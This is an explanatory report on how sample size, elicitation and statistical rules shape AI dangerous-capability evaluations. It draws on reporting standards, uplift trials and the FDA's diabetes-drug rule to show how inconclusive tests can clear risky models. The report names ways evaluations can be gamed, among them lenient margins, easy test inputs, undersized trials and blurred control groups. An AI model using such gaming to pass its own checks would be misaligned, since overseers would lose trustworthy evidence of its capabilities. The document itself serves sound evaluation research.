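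In a recent example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards was tested on running influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to doubt the result, but simulated targets would also be a reason to doubt a low score.

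Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 show that developers do not always behave as Righetti describes. The pattern also predates AI. *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm* found that regulators reviewing other products routinely accepted incomplete or flawed evidence of safety but examined evidence of harm much more critically.

### Can any test set an upper limit?

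Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can prove what a model can do but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out a model's best performance. A model that fails a test might later succeed with new tools, further training, or information in its prompt that teaches it a missing skill.

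Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If evaluators can train the model further and use versions without safeguards, and attackers can do neither, the evaluators' failure to draw out a dangerous ability is evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle but that current tests fall short. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not governments, and they lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases its weights. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

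*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, defends testing. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual incidents. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions and may be out of date when the next model appears. SecureBio suggests using a few good trials to find out which benchmark results predict real uplift, then running those benchmarks on every new model.

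SecureBio also argues that tests can rule capabilities out. If a model performs badly despite proper elicitation and clearly lacks the necessary knowledge, evaluators can be more confident that it does not pose the corresponding risk. SecureBio adds that such conclusions are "only as good as the elicitation behind them" and that a false negative is far worse than a false positive.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since Barnett and Thiergart deny that a failed test proves inability and SecureBio claims only that it makes inability more likely. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how far the model scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a systematic error would have to be 40 points to change the verdict on a model that scores 10%, but only 5 points for a model that scores 45%.

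The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says there is also less reason for confidence near a threshold because doubts grow about whether the tests measure the dangerous abilities and whether the threshold is in the right place. For more capable systems, the institute wants developers to add other arguments, for example that their safeguards prevent misuse.

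### Adding the two kinds of error

Poor elicitation only lowers scores, so evaluators should allow for it by raising only the upper limit of the interval. They can calculate that limit from sampling error and then add an allowance for what better elicitation might achieve. The next table does this for a model that solves 30% of the items, using 95% intervals.

| Items | Upper limit from sampling error | With 12 points for elicitation | With 25 points |
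|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| 400 | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 43% | 56% |

If the developer allows 12 points for systematic error, 100 items are too few to rule out a threshold of 50%, but 400 are enough. If it allows 25 points, even 10,000 items are too few, and the developer has to improve its elicitation or find other evidence. Sample size therefore still matters when there is systematic error, because sampling error adds to it.

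The allowance has to come from evidence about similar tasks, such as the gain from a larger computing budget or better tools. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 12 points on two benchmarks, but an allowance of that size would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo's hacking test, where the gain was 66 points on the first attempt. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, so that others can judge what they left untested.

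Doubts about a stand-in task are harder to express in percentage points. The developer can state them as a condition, for example, that the model's success rate is below 47% if these tasks are no harder than the real one. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each claim in a safety argument and using these to calculate the probability of the conclusion. They also warn that numbers can make an argument look more rigorous than current methods allow.

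Suppose a developer is 95% sure that sampling error has not misled it, 90% sure that its elicitation allowance is large enough and 80% sure that the stand-in tasks are suitable. Treating a 95% confidence level as a probability of this kind is not strictly correct, but it gives a rough guide. If the three judgements are independent, the whole argument has a 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, chance of holding. A much larger test that raised the first figure to 99.9% would increase that chance only to 72%, while evidence that raised confidence in the stand-in tasks to 95% would increase it to 81%.

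## What are developers asked to report about uncertainty?

Outsiders can work out what a test might have missed only if the developer publishes how many items, attempts or people it used and how much the results varied. Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to evaluate their models or report on their evaluations, but not to publish those figures. The detailed requests come from voluntary standards, and a developer that follows them can still draw its own conclusion.

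### Legal duties and official advice

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. None of these laws sets a minimum sample size or requires a confidence interval. Under SB 53, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but they could do so without mentioning how many people took part in a trial.

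The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the results are sound for the setting tested), external validity (they carry over to other settings) and reproducibility. A test too small to support its conclusion arguably lacks internal validity, but the Code sets no minimum number of items or participants.

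In the United States, NIST's guidance on AI testing is voluntary, so it does not require developers to publish uncertainty intervals. The guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions, and which of the two is being estimated affects how wide an interval should be.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological evaluations by who should see it. The public gets participant profiles, methods of analysis, high-level findings and limitations, while trusted networks get detailed analysis and interpretation of results. A developer could therefore publish "no significant uplift" as its high-level finding and withhold the confidence interval as detailed analysis. There is no security reason to withhold the interval, since it would hardly help an attacker.

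### The STREAM standard

The most specific requests are in STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. Four groups of criteria bear on sample size and uncertainty:

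| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The number of different items the model attempted | For a shortened test, its original length and how the developer chose the subset |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error | The number of runs |
| Human baseline | The number of people, their qualifications and their score | How the developer recruited them, and the uncertainty in their score |
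| Conclusion | What results would have changed it | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of items in a test because it helps readers judge whether the test has enough statistical power. But none of their criteria requires developers to calculate that power or to state a minimum detectable effect.

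The uncertainty criterion also has a gap. Developers choose the measure, so an interval could earn full credit even if it accounts for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of test questions. Suppose a model takes a 40-question test ten times, and its success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An interval based only on variation between runs would extend about 4 percentage points either way. One that also accounts for the choice of questions, as Miller's methods do, would extend about 10. With 100 runs, the first margin would shrink to 1.3 points, but the second only to 9.

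STREAM's example answer seems to use the narrower kind of interval, which reflects only variation between runs. In the example, an imaginary AI model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval has a margin of 5.2 points, and variation between runs alone would give a margin of 5.1. A developer that copied this approach would probably overstate the precision of its results.

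Under another criterion, developers are asked to report which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before testing. In the example for this criterion, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. The example includes no margin for sampling error. On a 48-question test, a model with a true success rate of 65% would score below 60% about a fifth of the time. Registering the cut-off in advance stops the developer from moving it later, but doesn't make the test more sensitive.

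The request for uncertainty in human scores is valuable because developers often treat the experts' average as a fixed line that a model is either above or below. In STREAM's example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The line could therefore be 10 points lower, and a model that scores 55% could be above it rather than below.

The scored part of STREAM doesn't cover trials with people, but McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such trials and added provisional advice in an appendix. Under that advice, developers should state clearly what a trial "does and doesn't have sufficient power to show", especially when limited resources lead to a small sample. They should also describe how they recruited participants, how much experience those people had with AI, and what they did to stop the control group from using it. The scored part also leaves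 out expert ratings like the ones Anthropic collected for its Mythos models, because they are not benchmarks. A developer can therefore satisfy every STREAM criterion without giving an interval for the evidence it relies on most.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the evaluations, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

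Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but no single evaluation came close to that total. The best-reported evaluation at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria in the Opus 4 report, 11 of 20 in the o3 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave labeled confidence intervals for it but left out the human experts' scores, while the other two companies gave the scores without labeled intervals. So no single report gave readers both the intervals and the scores they needed to compare the model with experts.

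None of the three developers said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Without that, readers cannot calculate the tests' power.

All three reports came out before STREAM did, so their scores are a baseline and don't measure compliance with it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to score.

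One of their case studies shows that a correct confidence interval can still mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using questions with a single correct choice. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required them to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A confidence interval around each 59% would not have revealed the difference hidden by the easier format. STREAM therefore asks developers to explain any departure from a test's recommended format.

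### Guidelines for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, gives the fullest advice on uplift trials. Its 33 guidelines are drawn mainly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, and cover any experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, including studies of productivity and education.

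Before a trial, researchers should publicly register the protocol and analysis plan, choose one primary outcome, and record the minimum detectable effect and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They should justify the sample size with a power analysis, assuming an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if they have no earlier results. Afterward, they should report the effect with a 95% interval and explain any departure from the plan.

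The guidelines advise researchers not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect without considering power and precision. They also advise considering an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The paper lists selective publication as a threat, giving the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities would instead have more reason to publish only the trial that found nothing. Registering trials in advance would let outsiders see that the others existed.

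For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. The stricter level is sensible when a company advertises that its product makes workers faster, but in a danger test under the must-demonstrate rule, it favors the developer by making dangerous effects harder to demonstrate. With 25 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.0 standard deviations for a two-sided test at 0.005, compared with 0.7 for a one-sided test at 0.05.

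Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they consider only harmful uses. They argue that missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They therefore recommend keeping the 0.05 significance level and planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. They also recommend correcting sparingly for multiple comparisons and reporting results with and without the corrections. Reporting both would have settled much of the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 footnote.

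Their advice depends heavily on what counts as the smallest effect of concern, and their example is a fivefold increase in performance. Active Site's laboratory trial had well over 95% power to detect an increase that large. A developer that chose a fivefold threshold could therefore meet the standard with a trial that would often fail to detect a doubling. Readers need to see the chosen effect and the reason for it, as well as the power.

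Dangerous-capability trials are harder to register publicly because the protocol may contain sensitive information. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register and review the methods before data collection. Under STREAM, a developer can similarly leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent party and that party confirms this in the report.

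Both sets of recommendations for trials are still proposals. The paper that proposes the 33 guidelines acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### What researchers who run trials report

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial that splits 110 people evenly into two groups has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.47 standard deviations. Most of the published trials of biological risk could detect only larger effects than that, but the median also covers fields such as software engineering and medicine, where recruitment can be easier. Only seven of the studies looked at worst-case misuse.

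The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues were mainly concerned about whether tasks were realistic, what the control group should be allowed to use, and whether results would apply to other people and later models. Paskov and colleagues therefore left statistical validity out of their framework. This is some evidence that larger samples alone would not satisfy the people who run these trials. Their samples may still have been too small, because a researcher can be unaware of an effect that a trial missed.

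Sample size came up indirectly, in discussions of cost and time. One interviewee had used law students in a study of legal work because practicing lawyers were too expensive. Rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, and the model may change or become outdated in the meantime. A developer with a release date may therefore choose a small trial now over a large one later. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several complementary studies instead of any single result.

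The interviewed researchers did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee found it hard to tell from developers' model reports whether participants had been given a day or a week, and whether they had taken a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the study reveals little about how developers choose the size of their own trials.

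### One null result, written twice

Imagine a trial in which 20 novices plan a laboratory procedure with an AI model and 20 others plan it with only the internet. Graders score each plan from 0 to 100. The developer could report the result like this:

> The model provided no significant uplift.

It could also report the same result like this:

> Participants with the model scored 5 points higher on average (95% interval: 8 points lower to 18 points higher). The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 16 points. Before the trial, we set 10 points as the smallest gain of concern. The result does not rule out a gain of that size.

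Both versions are true, but only the second shows that the trial was inconclusive. It assumes that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 20 × √(2/20), or 6.3 points. If the model really raised scores by 10 points, the trial would have had a slightly more than 50% chance of missing the effect.

The short version could also describe a far more informative trial, as the next table shows.

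| | 20 people per group | 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Short version | No significant uplift | No significant uplift |
| Observed gain | 5 points | 1 point |
| 95% interval | −8 to 18 | −3 to 5 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 16 points | 5 points |
| Is a 10-point gain ruled out? | No | Yes |

In an equivalence test, which applies the must-rule-out rule, the developer would assume that the model raises scores by at least 10 points and try to reject that assumption. With 20 people per group, the developer could reject it at the 5% level only if the people with the model scored slightly worse than those without it, so even a model that gave no help would pass less than half the time.

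Developers should calculate the minimum detectable effect from the planned sample and the expected variation, not from the observed gain. Power calculated from the observed gain is low whenever the result is not significant, so it adds no information beyond the p-value.

If a developer publishes only one figure with its verdict, the sample size is a good choice. Readers can use it to calculate the minimum detectable effect themselves, which is about 0.8 standard deviations for 20 people per group. Reporting the sample size takes a few words and reveals nothing dangerous.

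### Who decides after disclosure

STREAM covers only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can comply even if the underlying tests or risk assessments are highly flawed, as long as it gives reviewers enough information to discover the flaws. They also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could therefore publish the longer version of the imaginary result, be praised for its openness, and still classify the model as below the threshold.

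Similarly, OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its GPT-4 trial had low statistical power but still concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could object that only three chemists had rated it, but they could not require more experts or change the verdict.

Independent testing also leaves the developer to decide whether to add safeguards. SecureBio assesses some models before release and has published its own reports separately from the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In such a report, an outside tester can publicly contradict a developer, which isn't possible when only the developer discloses results.

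Disclosure can still give a developer a reason to run larger tests, because journalists, customers or courts may see a test that is too small as negligence. Registering criteria in advance adds to this pressure because outsiders can see when the developer has changed them. STREAM allows these changes if the developer acknowledges them.

But a developer can register a small trial, report its minimum detectable effect honestly and still count an inconclusive result as "below". To prevent this, someone other than the developer must enforce a rule that sets a minimum trial size or assigns the burden of proof.

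## How large should a test have to be before a negative result counts?

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected the smallest effect that matters. If that effect is a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a human uplift trial needs about 435 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site's laboratory trial had. A regulator could require trials of that size, or it could change the decision rule so that there is no longer an advantage to running a small test.

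Four remedies are possible: a minimum number of items or participants, a required power at a stated minimum detectable effect, a rule that the interval's upper end must fall below the threshold, and a safety margin that sets the test's trigger below the dangerous level. The table applies each to the earlier example, in which the danger threshold is a 50% success rate and the two models have true rates of 60% and 40%.

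| Remedy | Tasks | Chance of clearing the 60% model | Chance of clearing the 40% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 tasks | 100 | 38% | over 99% |
| 80% power to detect a 60% model | about 160 | about 20% | over 99% |
| Whole interval below 50% | 100 | under 1% | 62% |
| Raw score below a trigger of 40% | 100 | under 1% | 46% |

A minimum size and a power requirement both keep the must-demonstrate rule, so an inconclusive result still clears the model. The other two remedies almost never clear the 60% model, but they hold back the 40% model much more often.

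### A minimum number of tasks or people

A fixed minimum is the easiest requirement to check, and it would stop a developer from clearing a model based on five tasks or three experts. But it gives the developer no reason to run a larger test, and under the must-demonstrate rule, a developer over the threshold would run exactly the minimum.

A developer could also reach the required number without adding much information. It could write ten variations of each of ten tasks, pick tasks so hard that every model fails them, or recruit people who barely use the model. The rule would therefore have to count only independent tasks and define who qualifies as a participant.

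The size needed depends on the claim and on how often people succeed without AI, so no single number suits every test. Kaur compares AI testing with the early years of drug regulation, when the absence of side effects in small trials counted as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine adopted preregistered trials with adequate power.

### A required power at a stated effect

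A power requirement ties the size of the test to the effect it has to detect. If a share p₁ of people complete a task without AI and a share p₂ complete it with AI, the number needed in each group is

n = [z_α√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the z values are 1.96 and 0.842. A rise from 5% to 10% gives

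n = (1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708)²/0.05² ≈ 435,

or 870 people in all. A one-sided test would need about 340 per group. The number depends mostly on the effect that the trial has to detect:

| Completion with AI, if 5% finish without it | People per group for 80% power | For 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,430 |
| 10% | 435 | 720 |
| 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 25% | 50 | 80 |

The easiest way to game this requirement is to design the test to detect only a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example. A trial with 80 people per group is large enough to detect that increase with 95% power, but it would detect a doubling only about a fifth of the time.

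Optimistic planning has the same effect. A developer that expects 20% of the control group to finish will calculate that it needs only about 80 people per group to detect a doubling with 80% power. If only 5% finish, a trial of that size is far too small. Active Site's researchers made this kind of error in good faith. A regulator could guard against this by requiring developers to recalculate power from the control group's actual results, and by refusing to count a negative result if the power is too low.

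*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests aiming to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At its strict 0.005 significance level, doing so with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per group, compared with 100 to 175 at the usual 0.05. Finding out whether AI helps some types of people more than others takes roughly four times as many.

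The guidelines also draw on two checklists from medicine. SPIRIT covers what a trial's protocol should specify, and CONSORT covers what the published report should contain. The Active Site trial had low power, even though Hong and colleagues state that it satisfies the 2025 version of CONSORT. Following a reporting checklist can show readers that a sample is small, but it doesn't ensure that the sample is large enough.

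### Getting more information from each person

A trial can need far fewer than 435 people per group if it measures how far each person got, not just whether they finished. Suppose progress is normally distributed and the top 5% of people finish without AI. If AI moves everyone forward equally and doubles that share, average progress rises by 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting this effect by comparing average progress takes about 120 people per group. Detecting it by counting how many people reach a milestone that half the control group reaches takes about 190 per group.

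The milestones have to be in the right place. Hong and colleagues had preregistered one for each task, but most came too late in the procedure to separate people who made real early progress from those who made almost none. Scoring progress can also overstate danger. In the trial's DNA-cloning task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, and slightly fewer of its members finished. A developer trying to hide an effect could score only the steps where its model gives little help.

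Giving each person several tasks also reduces the number of people needed. With k tasks and a correlation of ρ between one person's results on different tasks, a trial needs

435 × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

people per group to detect the same rise in the average success rate. If ρ is 0.2, that is about 157 people with five tasks, 122 with ten and 87 with an unlimited number. The trial then measures help with a typical task and may miss a model that helps mainly with combining the steps.

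Several trials can also pool their data. Six trials the size of Active Site's would together have enough people, provided they measured the same outcome and AI had a similar effect in each. Developers could also share a control group. Three separate trials with 435 people per group would need 2,610 people, while three AI groups and one shared control group would need 1,740. Putting all three models in a single AI group would cut the total to 870, but developers could not then draw a conclusion about any one model.

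### The rule for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a must-rule-out rule for diabetes drugs in 2008, after signs that some of them harmed the heart. An FDA background paper (2018) describes the evidence. In a pooled analysis of five muraglitazar trials, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of other patients. Another analysis, of 42 trials, linked rosiglitazone to a 43% increase in heart attacks. Companies' approval trials could easily miss such risks, partly because some excluded patients with serious heart disease.

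FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to estimate the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious heart problems with the new drug divided by the rate without it. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Companies could pool their trials to meet the limit. The guidance was nonbinding, but FDA applied it to all new drugs for type 2 diabetes.

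This is closely related to equivalence testing, which starts by assuming a difference large enough to matter. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes the procedure for AI systems. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance and must reject both the possibility that the new system is worse by at least that much and the possibility that it is better by at least that much. In practice, a 90% interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margins.

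The FDA needed only the one-sided version of this test, called a non-inferiority test, because it had no reason to object to a drug that protects the heart. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are also one-sided, because a model that makes attackers less successful does not need safeguards against uplift.

The chosen limit determines how large a drug trial has to be. With equal groups and a drug that has no effect on risk, the number of heart problems a trial must record is about

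4(z_α + z_β)²/(ln R)²,

where R is the limit. With 90% power, this gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide that aimed to exclude a ratio of 1.8 before approval, enrolled 3,297 patients and was to continue until at least 122 events had occurred.

Uplift trials could borrow this design. Researchers would keep recruiting until a set number of people had succeeded, instead of fixing the number of participants. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 65 successes across both groups, and Active Site's trial had nine. Staff can count successes without learning which group they came from, so the count need not reveal which group is ahead.

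FDA also considered the estimate itself, writing that a ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. The lower end would then be above 1.25, so the trial would have shown that the drug raises the risk.

Active Site's trial would not have been enough to clear the models under the drug rule, because the interval for the ratio extended to 2.62. For a trial with a 5% completion rate in both groups, ruling out a doubling with 80% power would take about 620 people per group. If the limit were a difference of 5 percentage points instead of a ratio of 2, about 300 per group would be enough.

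*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how much the burden of proof matters when a developer replaces one model with another. In its example, the new model is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the upgrade only when the data show harm releases the worse model about 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which allows the upgrade only when the data show that any decline is within the tolerance, releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

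### What the drug rule cost and why FDA changed it

The heart trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and one of them, which tested saxagliptin, enrolled 16,492 patients. In 2013, the former FDA regulator G. Alexander Fleming said the trials added three to four years to the review process, according to AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*. He questioned the need for them when no other drug in the class had shown a problem.

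By 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance. None had found an increased heart risk, and some had found a reduced one. The *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* counts such unexpected benefits in the trials' favor, including evidence that canagliflozin helps the kidneys. AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes* reports that FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep ruling out heart risk for every new diabetes drug, and that advisers on both sides wanted to adjust the guidance.

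FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule and proposed minimum numbers instead. Companies should have data from at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 treated for two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. If a concern arises, FDA can still ask for data with enough adverse events to rule out a particular risk. Drug companies called the new numbers unnecessarily large and said they lacked justification, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

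A minimum number of patient-years is less precise than the rule it replaced. A trial with 4,000 patient-years would record about 20 heart problems if 0.5% of patients have one each year, and about 120 if 3% do. Requiring older and sicker patients partly fixes this.

The eight trials do not show that the rule was a mistake, because they provide no evidence about riskier drugs that companies may have abandoned to avoid failing it. They did give FDA a reason to relax the rule, since each clean result was some reassurance about similar drugs. In AI, a clean result for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor, so a regulator would have to be more careful than FDA about relaxing such a rule.

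### How developers could game an upper limit

Requiring the upper end of the interval to fall below the threshold rewards large tests of safe models, but it also gives developers a reason to make the two groups in a trial look alike. If a fifth of the AI group never uses the model and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, a true gain of 5 percentage points appears as 3. Adding participants would only make the estimate of that 3-point gain more precise.

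One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects this sort of cheating to be a bigger problem in AI studies than in drug trials, because AI models are much easier to get than experimental drugs. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Active Site blocked AI tools on its control group's devices, and only 4 of the group's 76 members reported using them occasionally.

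A developer could also choose a generous margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether wrapping a model in extra software changes its safety scores, using a margin of 2 percentage points. The researchers chose 2 points as the smallest difference they thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and also reported results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. At 2 points, 4 of 12 comparisons counted as equivalent. Publishing results for several margins lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on which one was chosen.

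Some proposals let the amount of testing vary. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing until an upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen failure falls below a preset limit, at which point the developer can deploy the system. The sequential method it uses accounts for repeated looks at the data. A developer could still game this rule by drawing the test inputs from easy cases.

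### A safety margin

A safety margin lowers the score at which the developer has to act. It should cover sampling error and any improvement in the model before the next test. Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so a model could cross a threshold between them.

Suppose the dangerous level is a 50% success rate and the developer expects a gain of up to 10 points before it tests again. With 100 tasks, allowing for sampling error at the 5% level takes off another 8 points, so the trigger should be about 32%. With 20 tasks, it takes off 18 points, which lowers the trigger to about 22%. A margin that shrinks as the test grows rewards developers for running larger tests, while a fixed margin does so only for models below the trigger.

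Several frameworks include an early warning, such as Google's alert thresholds, without tying it to the size of the test. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line" below the dangerous "red line", with only basic testing for models under the yellow line and stricter safety measures for models above it. If crossing an early-warning line leads only to more testing, the developer can run a small follow-up test and still clear the model.

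A margin with no number is even easier to game. Anthropic's earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), let the company keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The quoted passage does not define "sufficiently", so outsiders could not check whether a model was far enough below the thresholds.

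### Cost, time, experts and hazards

Large trials are expensive, but money may not be the main obstacle. Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, writes in an essay for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, cost $2.9 million. At the Active Site trial's average cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost about $10.8 million. Righetti reports that most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure should be lower.

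Time is a more serious problem. A team of four spent much of a year on planning, approvals and recruitment before the laboratory work, which took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release. Requiring a full trial before every release would delay each model by months, or push developers toward short written exercises that are easier to run but less realistic.

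Righetti considers skilled staff the main bottleneck, especially people who can manage such complicated trials. He expects trials with expert teams to be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 50 people per group, even with a one-sided test. For a threshold involving world-leading weapons specialists, there may not be 50 suitable people willing to take part. If there are not, the test cannot meet a minimum size, and the regulator has to decide whether to presume the model safe or dangerous.

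Larger trials also teach more people potentially dangerous skills. Active Site used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself and reports that an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. Participants did the procedures as separate tasks and never combined them into one process. These precautions make a larger trial more acceptable but less like a real attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well a safe task stands in for a dangerous one. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest that results on the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on the other. That could leave nearly three quarters unexplained, so even a very large trial of such a task would be weak evidence about the dangerous one.

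### Regular trials shared between developers

To solve the timing problem, Righetti proposes separating large trials from individual releases. Researchers would run a trial about every six months and test several companies' models together. Between trials, developers would use benchmarks that the trials had helped to validate, much as SecureBio suggests. Companies could fund the work jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run it. Once researchers have recruited participants, they can easily add another model, but they still need enough people using that model to reach a separate verdict on it.

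Shared trials would also change the incentives, because no single developer would choose the sample size, tasks or outcome measure. The organizers would still need to be independent of the companies funding the trial. Two funders of the Active Site trial, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders gave advice on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

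Between trials, estimates of uplift would depend heavily on benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when an AI model's predicted uplift passes a limit. Two trials a year would provide only six rounds of data in three years. If each round were as precise as Active Site's, the predictions would be very uncertain.

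Repeated trials also need a stable comparison. Everyday tools keep gaining AI features, so a control group in 2028 may do better than one in 2025. If each trial compares new models only with the tools of the day, each increase can look small even when the total is large. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping one control group without any AI would avoid it.

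Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. It can't add them to weights that people have already downloaded. FDA similarly applied the looser of its two limits before approval and the stricter one afterward. For a model with downloadable weights, the stricter limit would have to apply before release.

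He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because safeguards take months to develop. Having them ready would make such a result less disruptive and so weaken the incentive to avoid it.

### Who should choose the smallest effect that matters?

A developer that decides the smallest effect of concern can make almost any trial look large enough by setting it high. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, but a developer could still choose a lenient threshold at that stage.

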